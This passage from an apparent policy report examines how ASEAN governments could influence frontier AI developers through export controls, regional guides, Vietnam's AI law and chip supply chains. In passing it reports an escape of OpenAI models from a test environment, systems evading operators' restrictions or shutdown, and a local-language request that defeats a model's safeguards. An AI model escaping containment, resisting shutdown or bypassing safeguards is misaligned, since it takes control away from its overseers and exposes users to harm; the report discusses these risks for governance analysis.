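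*Beyond the Matrix*, by Hpone Thit Htoo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to ASEAN. The bloc's AI guides are voluntary, and its members start from very different levels. One index of government readiness for AI ranks Singapore second in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. Rules for data centres are only beginning to appear. If one country forbids some work, companies can therefore move it to a neighbour that does not check. Htoo's main example comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had carried training data into Malaysia to use restricted chips there.

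Htoo recommends that ASEAN's framework cover AI chip use, cross-border data transfers and rules on where companies must store data. Acting is in the region's own interest, because the US government was already considering tighter limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. A government that closed its own gaps might keep its access to chips and the investment that comes with them.

The argument does not depend on the rivalry between the United States and China. Chua and colleagues want every ASEAN member to reach a minimum standard of AI governance, partly to reduce harm that spills over borders. Their minimum includes a national strategy, a set of principles and some policy on frontier systems, and might also include "red lines" for developing AI that equals or surpasses people across many kinds of work. MIRI says its proposed halt could work without every country, provided that a coalition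 controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter those outside it. Such a coalition would worry about gaps such as a country that stayed out, had many data centres and did not check how they were used.

The case does not settle whether the controls deserve this help. Htoo describes the region as a front in America's effort to extend its lead in AI, but a longer lead does not by itself make models safer. The weak safeguards on Kimi K3 suggest that it can matter which companies have the most computing power. However, the escape from OpenAI's test environment the same month shows that American developers make dangerous mistakes too. The rules also change. In 2025 the United States required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision, as Brookings notes. If a customs service builds its work around American rules, Washington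 may later bargain those rules away.

### Where the three approaches conflict

If Tanjung tried all three approaches at once, its ministries would soon undermine each other. Suppose its customs service opens its records to American inspectors and promises to stop every restricted shipment. The trade ministry can then no longer threaten to let shipments through, or to sell to China, if Washington refuses Tanjung's scientists access to a model. If the ministry makes the threat anyway, Washington has reason to doubt the customs service's promise.

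Testers at Tanjung's science ministry discover that a request in the local language defeats a new model's safeguards. Participation requires them to tell the developer at once. A negotiator would prefer to withhold the finding until the developer offered something in return, which would leave users exposed. A developer that suspected the testers of withholding findings might stop sharing models with them.

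Real governments already face versions of these choices. Malaysia describes its policy as neutral, and a former trade minister has said this includes buying chips from both Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) argues that ASEAN members should keep drawing on both countries, because Chinese models are cheaper and the June restrictions showed the risk of relying on American ones. It makes an exception for Cambodia and Laos, where building basic skills matters far more than hedging.

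Washington may not allow that freedom for long. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter telling partners that membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain grouping, was incompatible with "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The department declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the letter was ever sent. Kazakhstan has signed up to both Pax Silica and its Chinese-initiated rival. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes the country as benefiting from American and Chinese investment but being in a "very precarious spot".

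Closing gaps therefore tends to mean accepting Washington's terms, since the United States wrote the main controls. But some rules could apply equally to American and Chinese companies, such as a rule against AI-assisted fraud or a minimum standard for data centres. There is little room for neutrality on chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Malaysia and Singapore as caught between competing regulatory regimes for semiconductors, and finds that American lobbying against Chinese suppliers of undersea cables often comes with an implied threat of less investment.

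Participation suffers when any side loses trust. Chua and colleagues want ASEAN to sign agreements with the international network of AI safety institutes, which includes Western countries, as well as with India's institute and the China AI Safety and Development Association. These bodies have little contact with one another, and ASEAN could connect them. But an American developer may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an institute that also works with Chinese researchers. Ee and Kraprayoon, who want ASEAN to work more closely with Washington and London, note that Chinese spies often target governments in the region. A testing institute would need very good security, and perhaps separate teams, before both sides would trust it.

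Two of the approaches can still reinforce each other. A government that reliably enforces chip controls might ask for early access to American models in return, and use it for testing. The region would then be offering Washington something it wants without appearing to blackmail it. But the government would have leverage only if it could stop enforcing the controls when the United States broke its word, and doing so would risk its own supply of chips.

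### Cruxes

Each of these questions has an answer that would favour one approach over another.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers repair faults that outside testers report, even when the repair delays a release? | Participation can change models without threats. | Testers need something to trade. |
| Could developers get the same languages and field knowledge by hiring people directly? | Governments add little by taking part. | Governments have something scarce to offer. |
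| Would a coalition survive a separate American offer to one of its members? | Pooled chokepoints could delay a developer by months. | Members would pay the price of a threat that fails. |
| Would its members spend their bargaining power on safety when they also want access? | Bargaining could change how developers build models. | Bargaining changes only who can use them. |
| Does limiting who can buy advanced chips make frontier AI safer? | Closing gaps is safety policy. | Closing gaps mainly helps one side in a rivalry. |
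| Can Washington keep chips from prohibited buyers without Southeast Asian inspectors? | Enforcement earns the region little in return. | Enforcement is itself a source of leverage. |
| Will American and Chinese institutions both confide in a government that works with the other? | A state can hedge and take part in testing. | It has to choose its partners. |

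## What ASEAN's AI guides ask, and of whom

ASEAN has published two common guides on how organisations should handle AI, the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 (ASEAN, 2024) and the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* in January 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Both are voluntary and leave national law unchanged. They mostly do not set out what the region wants from frontier developers. The first is a manual for organisations that build or use AI, and the second is a list of projects for ASEAN's own policymakers.

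### The 2024 guide

The first guide covers "traditional AI" in commercial use, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend. ChatGPT had been public for fourteen months when the guide came out, but apart from a short list of their risks, ASEAN left systems that generate text and images to a later document. The guide defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, which includes both OpenAI and a three-person software firm in Da Nang. A "deployer" is anyone who uses or implements an AI system.

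The guide starts from seven principles:

- transparency and explainability: people know when they are dealing with AI and can get an understandable reason for its decisions
- fairness and equity: deployers test for bias and correct it
- security and safety: deployers assess risks before launch, guard against attacks and make sure that humans can step in
- human-centricity: the system benefits people and does not manipulate them
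- privacy and data governance: organisations protect personal data and control who sees it
- accountability and integrity: deployers answer for what their systems decide
- robustness and reliability: the system copes with errors and unexpected input

ASEAN then asks organisations to do four things. The first is to give named people responsibility for AI, perhaps with an ethics board, although ASEAN accepts that a board may be too much for a small company. The second is to decide how much control humans keep. The third is to manage the system from defining the problem, through data collection and testing, to monitoring after launch. The fourth is to tell customers and staff about the system and give them a way to complain.

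To decide how much control humans keep, the organisation estimates how likely the system is to harm someone and how serious the harm would be. If both are low, the system can run by itself, as when a shopping site recommends products. If the risk is high, the system should only advise and a person should decide, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. For risks in between, a person may supervise the system and take over when something goes wrong. ASEAN warns that people who repeatedly approve correct outputs may stop checking them. It sets no figures for likelihood or severity and does not prohibit any use of AI, so each organisation sets its own thresholds and limits.

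### A bank with a foreign model

Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur builds a customer service chatbot on an American company's model. Although the chatbot is generative AI, the first guide's recommendations still apply to it under the expanded guide. If it handles 50,000 conversations a month and one per cent contain a mistake, 500 customers a month get wrong information. When the mistake is about a transfer fee, the bank can refund the money, so supervision and a complaints channel may be enough. Later the bank wants the chatbot to decide on loans. With the same error rate, someone could now lose a home or a business, so the software should only recommend and a loan officer should decide.

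ASEAN also expects the bank, as the deployer, to tell customers they are talking to a machine, test the chatbot with hostile and unexpected questions, check that it doesn't serve some groups worse than others, and watch for declining performance.

ASEAN's guidance affects the American company mainly through its contract with the bank. ASEAN suggests that deployers use contracts to require developers to provide information about the model's training data, development and safeguards. A bank that buys a standard product may not get this information, in which case it should assess how much the gap matters and whether the product is still suitable. For example, if the developer won't say how much Malay text it used in training, the bank can run its own tests or choose another model.

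In this arrangement, only breaking the contract could have legal consequences. But a single bank will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, and the developer is unlikely to change a frontier model to keep one customer.

The recommendations to governments require even less of foreign developers. ASEAN advises national governments to train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools for testing and documenting AI, and inform citizens. At the regional level, it proposes setting up a working group, adapting the guide to cover generative AI, and collecting good examples. Governments could follow all eight recommendations without asking a frontier developer to change anything.

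### The expanded guide

The second guide is for policymakers at the ASEAN level and expressly excludes recommendations to national policymakers. Its proposals are "areas for ASEAN to explore", so every provision is formally addressed to the member states acting together. Developers and deployers would have something to follow only if the states finished developing the proposals.

| Subject | What the states would do together | Who would then have to act |
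|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold forums and perhaps draft a voluntary framework that divides responsibility | Developers, cloud providers, deployers and users |
| Development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree what developers should disclose | Developers, and deployers that test what they buy |
| Testing | Develop regional benchmarks and list preferred tools | Developers, deployers and independent testers |
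| Incident reporting | Agree what counts as an incident and how to track it | Mainly deployers |
| Security | Share knowledge of attacks, encourage rewards for finding flaws and write guidelines | Developers, deployers and state cybersecurity agencies |
| Content provenance | Share ways of marking AI-generated material and collect examples | Developers and online platforms, with states enforcing any rules |

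The disclosure proposal could matter most to a frontier developer. ASEAN compares the disclosure to a food label, which would give deployers the facts they need without exposing trade secrets. If banks across the region all asked for the same facts, a developer that refused would risk losing more than one contract. Still, disclosure may change only a developer's documents and not the model, an objection Christoph raised about European rules.

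ASEAN argues that outside assessors can make test results more credible, but acknowledges that reliable methods are still in development and that the field needs enough independent testers. It wants benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures. Its main testing example is Project Moonshot, a free Singaporean toolkit that runs standard tests on applications built on language models and automates attempts to make them misbehave.

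The provisions on incidents are more preliminary. ASEAN proposes a shared understanding of what counts as an AI incident, possibly based on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It suggests that reporting duties should depend on severity, but does not propose that anyone report AI failures to a government. Until members agree on more than that, the same chatbot could fail in the same way at banks in Manila and Hanoi without either bank learning of the other's failure.

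ASEAN considers watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin for AI-generated images and video. It acknowledges that people can alter some watermarks and remove some records, and that the technology therefore needs enforcement, which it leaves to national governments.

### What the guides contain on frontier risks

The 2024 guide does not discuss AI-assisted weapons development or loss of control over an advanced system. It recommends that people be able to take over or shut down a safety-critical system, such as a self-driving car. This is a precaution against malfunction and would not be enough for a system that worked around its operators' restrictions.

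The expanded guide has a page on frontier and systemic risks "for future consideration". It mentions help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, more effective cyberattacks, and self-improving systems that pursue goals harmful to people. ASEAN describes these risks as not yet widespread in the region and reports a broad consensus that AI at the time could not escape human control. Eighteen months later, OpenAI failed to contain several of its models. That was far less serious than a permanent loss of control, but it is a good reason to consider these risks now.

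Two recommendations elsewhere in the expanded guide touch on these risks. ASEAN suggests that security guidelines take account of AI-written phishing messages and code, and that national AI safety institutes share their research. But neither guide contains:

- a compute threshold above which developers should take extra precautions
- a list of dangerous capabilities to test for before release
- a level of risk at which a developer should delay or withhold a model
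- measures to protect a model's weights from theft
- a request that developers warn governments in the region after a serious failure
- a warning that nobody can withdraw open weights after publication

The expanded guide does raise the growing use of computing power, but as a problem of energy, emissions and water.

ASEAN's guides come closest to a release condition in a case study from the first guide, which describes Singaporean civil servants who build products on language models. They can experiment freely within their own team, but need a central group's approval before outside users test a product and again before the full launch. Regulators could in principle set similar stages for a frontier model, but Singapore's government applies these only to its own teams.

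### Who shaped the texts

Both guides draw heavily on Singapore's domestic frameworks. The first guide's four areas of work are the same as those in Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* of 2020, and ASEAN adapted its risk questionnaire from a Singaporean self-assessment guide. The nine headings of the expanded guide match those of Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI. Three of the first guide's six case studies are Singaporean.

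*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts ASEAN among the regional bodies developing "indigenous" AI frameworks. "Indigenous" describes the governments that adopted the guides better than the guides' content. The drafters of both guides used texts from UNESCO, the OECD, the EU and the United States as well as Singapore's frameworks, and the expanded guide also lists Chinese texts.

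Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported in October 2023 that Meta, IBM and Google had received a confidential draft of ASEAN's first AI guide for comment. An IBM executive welcomed the draft's similarity to voluntary American guidelines. Unlike the EU's planned AI Act, the draft named no unacceptable uses, and it asked companies to consider cultural differences. The final guide kept both features, but they were already in the draft Reuters saw, so keeping them doesn't show that the companies' comments had any effect.

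Industry was even more closely involved in the second guide. ASEAN consulted experts from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, cited its estimate that generative AI could bring the Asia-Pacific region nearly S$6 trillion by 2038, and used its internal AI programme as one of four case studies. Accenture gains when more companies adopt AI, which is a reason to read the guide's optimistic passages with some care, but its involvement is not evidence that anyone removed a stricter provision.

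The EU and its member states, by contrast, sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to lobby for rules requiring companies to disclose AI-generated and copyrighted content, the Japan Times (2023) reported. ASEAN did not adopt binding rules. It did agree to explore labelling AI-generated content, but that idea was not unique to the EU.

### Why voluntary, and what that costs

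The best argument for voluntary guidance is that many ASEAN members could not enforce anything stronger. Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, by Kristina Fong, reports that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not put personal data protection laws into effect by early 2026. In Timor-Leste, only about 34 per cent of people used the internet in 2023. An analyst told DW, the German broadcaster, that strict rules could overburden governments and start-ups. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* likewise describes the light-touch approach as recognising members' different capacities.

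This explains why ASEAN did not impose one demanding law on everyone. It is a weaker reason for asking so little of frontier developers, because they are few and have large legal and technical staffs. A short list of requests to those companies would not have burdened a start-up in Phnom Penh.

Voluntary guides are also quicker to write than laws. ASEAN finished its second guide less than a year after the first, whereas Thailand's draft AI law made little progress for two years after 2023 while officials adapted its European template to local conditions. Because AI changes every few months, this speed is useful, but only if ASEAN keeps revising the guides.

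There is less evidence for the argument from investment. Technology executives told Reuters that a light approach limits compliance costs and leaves more room for innovation, but the Reuters report has no figures on investment won or lost. Officials in three ASEAN countries also argued for waiting, because they thought the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits.

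Like ASEAN, the G7 has preferred soft rules for advanced AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the G7's code of conduct also lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way.

ASEAN does not fine or inspect companies that ignore the guides, or require them to explain themselves. This matters less for the bank in Kuala Lumpur, which already wants to avoid angry customers and trouble with its regulator, so free advice may help it. But a frontier developer racing a competitor to release a model has a commercial reason to shorten its tests. A voluntary guide doesn't remove that reason, even if its advice is right.

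### Evidence of use

The clearest evidence that the first guide has influenced a government comes from Brunei. It was one of four ASEAN members with no AI strategy before the guide was published, and by the end of 2025 it had issued its own voluntary guide. Fulcrum reports that Brunei cited ASEAN's text as a key source.

ASEAN has also set up the working group it proposed in 2024. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. The group therefore has a channel to two companies that could act on a joint request about disclosure or testing, if its members agreed on one.

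There is much less evidence from companies. The case studies do not show that the guides changed anyone's behaviour, because some of the work came before the guides. Accenture started its programme in 2022, and the Vietnamese company VinAI launched its language model, PhoGPT, in 2023. Fong's review gives no count of companies that follow the guides and names no frontier developer that has changed a model, a test or a release because of them.

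ASEAN has meanwhile turned to helping governments prepare for AI. The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap* (ASEAN, 2025) sets out a plan to 2030 and includes a method for scoring each country's readiness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*, the roadmap offers steps suited to each member's needs and abilities. Its targeted actions cover internal governance, skills, risk management and regional cooperation, and the section on skills is the longest.

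In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao (2025) called the expanded guide and the Roadmap "practical tools" for member states and said the planned safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, would support the Roadmap. Much of this is the domestic preparation that Leicht recommends. It is probably also more useful to a ministry in Vientiane with a handful of AI specialists than a list of demands that OpenAI could ignore.

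## Do national roadmaps and laws reach foreign developers?

In March 2026, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law also applies to foreign companies, so an American or Chinese developer that offers a chatbot in Vietnam has legal duties, mostly concerning documents, labels and accidents. Other governments in the region have relied mainly on voluntary guidance, roadmaps and draft laws.

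### Six countries compared

| Country and main texts | Legal force | Who has duties | Foreign providers | Duties specific to general-purpose models | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vietnam:** Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025), Decree 142 and Decision 33 (2026) | Binding | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Covered; need a local contact for high-risk systems | None | Suspension, recall and compensation; a separate decree sets fines |
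| **Singapore:** National AI Strategy 2.0 (2023), framework for generative AI (2024), testing toolkits | Voluntary | Nobody; the advice is for developers and deployers | Same advice as for local companies | Suggested safety tests | None under these texts |
| **Malaysia:** roadmap for 2021–2025, planned AI Governance Bill | Roadmap voluntary, bill not yet law | Developers and deployers, under the bill | Depends on the final bill | Depends on the final bill | Depends on the final bill |
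| **Indonesia:** national strategy (2020), ethics circular (2023), draft roadmap (2025) | Voluntary | Nobody; the advice is for companies and online services | Separate internet rules require registration | None | None under these texts; the government can block unregistered services |
| **Thailand:** draft principles for an AI law (2025) | Draft | Mainly providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Would need a local representative | None yet | None yet |
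| **Philippines:** several bills, including Senate Bill 25 (2025) | Draft | Depends on which bill passes | Depends on which bill passes | None yet | None yet |

Malaysia's bill would impose duties on both developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expects to bring the bill to Parliament early in 2027, and that it would require stricter controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems. Companies making chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that Gobind told Parliament in late November that the bill would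 also set up incident reporting so the government could spot patterns and improve safeguards.

In October 2026 the minister described the bill partly as a response to AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. This aim is unusual for the region. If the bill made developers test their models for this behaviour, it would reach further into frontier development than Vietnam's law does. If it only required a Malaysian company to be able to shut down its customer service software, foreign developers would have little to do.

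Indonesia's AI policies are weaker than its internet rules. In July 2022 the government blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam for missing a deadline to register, and restored access as the companies complied. Officials drafted an AI roadmap and an ethics code in 2025 and planned to issue both as presidential regulations, which would carry more weight than the country's 2023 AI circular.

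Thai officials consulted the public in 2025 on principles for a law that would require foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a local representative. The Philippine Congress has several competing bills. Senate Bill 25, which Senator Pia Cayetano filed in 2025, would create a national AI commission. The five remaining ASEAN members are at an earlier stage, though Brunei has a voluntary guide.

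### Launching a chatbot in Vietnam

Suppose an American developer launches a new chatbot for Vietnamese consumers in December 2026. Vietnam's law defines a developer as whoever designs or trains a system or model and controls its technical methods, data or parameters. A provider is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. The American company is both. Under the law, which the government's news service has translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it has to do four things before launch:

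1. Classify the chatbot's risk. A system is high-risk if it could do significant harm to people, the public interest or national security. It is medium-risk if it could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. A general chatbot would probably be medium-risk.
2. Write a dossier to support the classification.
3. Notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal.
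4. Design the chatbot so that users know it is AI, and put machine-readable marks on any audio, images or video it produces.

The company does not have to wait for official approval to launch. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) that the notification is a self-declaration and that the portal automatically returns an identification code. The dossier covers the system's purpose, users, main types of input data and measures against risk. The company can reuse equivalent international documents, and generally does not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. A developer that has prepared documents for Europe could therefore reuse much of that work.

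The ministry opened the portal for this procedure on 28 August 2026, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), almost six months after the law took effect. Chatbots already operating in Vietnam before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply. Systems in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027.

After launch, the company's main duty is to deal with serious incidents. If the chatbot contributes to a death or disrupts a public service, for example, the company has to fix, suspend or recall it, notify the authorities and preserve the relevant logs. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it has 72 hours to send a preliminary report on an urgent incident and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up report within 15 days. The ministry can check medium-risk systems through reports, random inspections or independent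 assessments. It can suspend the service if it finds that the company classified the chatbot dishonestly.

High-risk systems face stricter rules, but Decree 142 ties that status to a list issued by the prime minister (MLex, *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines*, 2026). The list contains 46 systems, most of them related to transport (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). Its sectors are education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and justice (Nguyen, *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated*, 2026). Because the list goes by sector, a chatbot would not be high-risk just because its model can find software vulnerabilities.

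### When someone else builds the product

The duties move if a Vietnamese bank buys access to the same model and builds its own system to decide on loans. The bank is then the provider as well as the deployer, because it put the system into use under its own name. If the system is on the high-risk list, the bank must check that it meets the law's requirements, keep technical records and make sure staff can intervene. For some listed systems, an independent organisation must do this check. The American developer must help if there is a serious incident, but it does not have to prove to the ministry that its model is safe.

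The bank also has to compensate customers for harm, even if it followed all the rules. It can then ask the developer for the money back, subject to any agreement between them. If the bank pays $300,000 and the contract caps the developer's liability at $50,000, the bank bears the other $250,000. A developer with enough bargaining power to set the contract's terms therefore has little financial reason to change the model.

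If the American company sold a high-risk lending system under its own brand, it would have to do the compliance work itself and keep a legal contact in Vietnam. If that system also required independent certification, the company would need a local office or authorised representative. Tilleke & Gibbins find it unclear how this rule applies to services provided from abroad.

A Chinese developer that only publishes a model's weights would have even less to do. According to index.vn, classification under Decree 142 applies to AI systems, and to a model only when it is a component of a specific system. A company in Hanoi that turned the weights into an app would be the provider, and would do the classifying and notifying. The law requires developers to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. It is also debatable whether posting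 weights on a foreign website counts as taking part in AI activities in Vietnam.

In these cases, the developer does not have to test for dangerous capabilities before release, protect the weights from theft or delay a model that fails a test. The law bans developing AI for certain purposes, such as using simulated persons to systematically deceive people in ways that cause serious harm. A general-purpose model that could be misused in this way is still legal if its developer did not build it for that purpose.

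### The duties that Vietnam dropped

Vietnam's government had considered going further. Its September 2025 draft included separate duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and risk reduction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Models that posed systemic risks would also have needed cybersecurity measures and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These provisions drew heavily on the EU's AI Act.

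*Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025) reports that by late November the drafters had cut the duties for general-purpose models and removed requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data locally. The law that passed on 10 December uses the term "general-purpose" only for models that the state wants to help build. In February 2026, officials consulted on a draft implementing decree that included a local-operations requirement for foreign AI providers, but the decree the prime minister signed in April left it out, according to Digital Policy Alert.

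The software trade group BSA had commented on that decree's proposed local contact rule and asked for a longer consultation. Its comments show that the industry was paying attention, but not that BSA caused the change. Vietnam's ministry had other reasons to simplify, since it wanted to attract AI investment and had written its first draft in about a month.

The government also weakened the fines. VietNamNet reported that an earlier draft allowed fines of up to 2 per cent of a repeat offender's worldwide revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could have been fined up to $400 million. The National Assembly passed the law without revenue-based penalties, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*, and left the size of the fines to a separate decree.

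A draft decree for Vietnam's wider digital technology industry gives some idea of the usual scale of fines. It would cap them at 200 million dong (about $8,000) for organisations, according to LuatVietnam's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million*. That amount would be trivial for a frontier developer. The power to suspend a service matters more, because the developer would lose its Vietnamese customers during the suspension.

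### How Singapore compares with nineteen other jurisdictions

Vietnam is not unusual in regulating products more strictly than models. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the European Union as one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for four kinds of provision: assessments of large-scale risk, evaluations of models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reports of serious incidents. They worked from the official texts, used AI to help extract the provisions, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing.

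The study found 101 relevant instruments, but only 22 per cent of their provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most named a type of test without setting a pass mark.

According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But the detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding provision that applies to the company that built the model. South Korea separately requires AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. The Korean case is relevant to ASEAN governments because it suggests that a country much smaller than the EU can at least write such duties into law.

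Singapore has provisions in all four areas. It publishes unusually practical advice on testing, including how to simulate particular technical attacks, but following it is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found only one firm commitment on evaluation, the government's promise in its 2023 strategy to test frontier models itself. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI proposes a baseline of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers. It also proposes an incident reporting system, which was not yet operating.

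Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework was the only instrument in the sample from outside the EU that called for an assessment, before release, of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that follows the framework does not have to share the result with the government, so officials might never learn it.

The study examines written rules, so it cannot show whether anyone obeys them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The same could be true in Singapore, where companies value good relations with regulators, but the researchers did not test this. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random and left out military and national security rules. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores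 best.

The other important limitation for Southeast Asia is that the sample omits Vietnam. Including it would have added binding provisions but probably would not have overturned the conclusion about developers, because Vietnam requires checks on listed products and not on the models behind them.

### Would one country's rule change the model everywhere?

In *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, the lawyers Le and Do call the law a clear manifestation of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe. They mean that Vietnam adopted European legal ideas. That doesn't show whether European or Vietnamese rules make developers change their models for everyone.

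The EU's data protection law is the usual example of a rule that changed products worldwide. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones for other customers. Schwab and colleagues report that Christoph doubts most AI rules will work this way, because developers can comply by changing just the paperwork for each market. Iradukunda, however, thinks separate models would cost too much.

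Both arguments can be right, because they are about different kinds of rule.

| What a government requires | What the developer changes | Can it limit the change to one country? | In Vietnam's law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk dossier and a notification | Documents | Yes, cheaply | Yes |
| A notice that the user is talking to AI | The app | Yes, cheaply | Yes |
| Marks on generated images and video | The software that produces them | Yes, though one version may be simpler | Yes |
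| Refusal of particular requests | Filters around the model, or its training | Yes, if filters are enough | No general rule |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge from the training data | The model | Only by training a second model | No |
| Safety tests before launch in that country | The local launch date | Yes, by launching elsewhere first | Only for high-risk systems |

The last row is a problem for any government that wants to make testing compulsory. If Vietnam required three months of tests before a chatbot could launch there, the developer could release it in the United States on schedule and in Vietnam three months later. Vietnamese consumers would be safer from faults in the chatbot itself, but criminals abroad could still use it against them during those three months.

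### Market size and the option of leaving

A developer can also leave a country. Suppose a developer makes $10 million a year in profit in Vietnam, and the government requires the developer's model to refuse some dangerous requests. If a filter for Vietnamese users would cost $1 million a year, the developer would install it and keep the model unchanged everywhere else.

Suppose filters are not enough, because the rule concerns what the model itself has learned. A separate model for Vietnam would cost $30 million a year. If changing the model for everyone cost only $4 million, the developer would make that change, and people in other countries would benefit too. But if the worldwide change cost $25 million, perhaps because it delayed a release, the developer would lose less by giving up its Vietnamese profits.

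So a rule changes the model everywhere only if the worldwide change costs less than a local version and less than the profits from that market. Large markets meet this condition more often. Vietnam accounts for roughly 0.4 per cent of world output, ASEAN for a little under 4 per cent and the EU for about a sixth. If profits were proportional to output, the developer in the example would make about $90 million a year in ASEAN and about $400 million in the EU. It would then accept the $25 million change if all of ASEAN demanded it. This is a good argument for common regional rules, although eleven national parliaments or governments would have to adopt them separately.

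The example leaves out several things. Profits may not follow output, since people in poorer countries are more likely to use free versions. A developer might stay in an unprofitable market because it expects growth or doesn't want a Chinese or American rival to take its place. But the US government might support a company that refused to comply, as Leicht expects it to do in Europe.

Companies have held products back even from the EU. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a model there that handled both images and text, citing uncertainty about regulation. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data. It restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy's order led to changes in the service but not in what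 the model could do.

In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Within days, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for users everywhere. It also blocked some related image requests, but only in countries where they were illegal. Both governments restored access within about a month.

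The Grok case is some evidence that Southeast Asian governments can affect a foreign developer's safety measures beyond their own borders. They acted quickly, using internet rules they already had. However, British and Californian authorities were investigating at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed. The company also announced restrictions on the product, not a retrained model. And the harm was visible to anyone with an account, whereas a government would need expert testers to discover that a model could help make a weapon.

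A government can also set conditions as a customer. According to Schwab and colleagues, Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires testing before public bodies start using a product and again after a major model update. These conditions bind only companies that sell to the government. A ministry in Manila could put similar terms in its next contract without waiting for Congress to pass a bill, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to supply evidence of testing. If the contract covered only a few thousand licences, the developer would probably supply test results it already had.

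## Does chip assembly and testing give the region leverage?

Few frontier developers would change a model to keep their customers in Vietnam or Thailand. They might find the region's factories harder to do without, because these have about a fifth of the world's capacity for assembling, packaging and testing chips. But the factories mostly handle ordinary chips, and a government that held up shipments would probably hurt its own economy more than it hurt a developer.

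### From design to server

Training depends on AI accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Engineers design the circuits, and a fabrication plant prints them on a silicon wafer. Memory makers stack chips to make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a base called a substrate. Testers reject the faulty units, and another factory builds the working ones into servers.

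The market shares in the table come from *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association. Most of the national roles come from *Mapping ASEAN's position in the global semiconductor industry* (Tritto, 2025).

| Step | Who leads | Southeast Asia's part |
|---|---|---|
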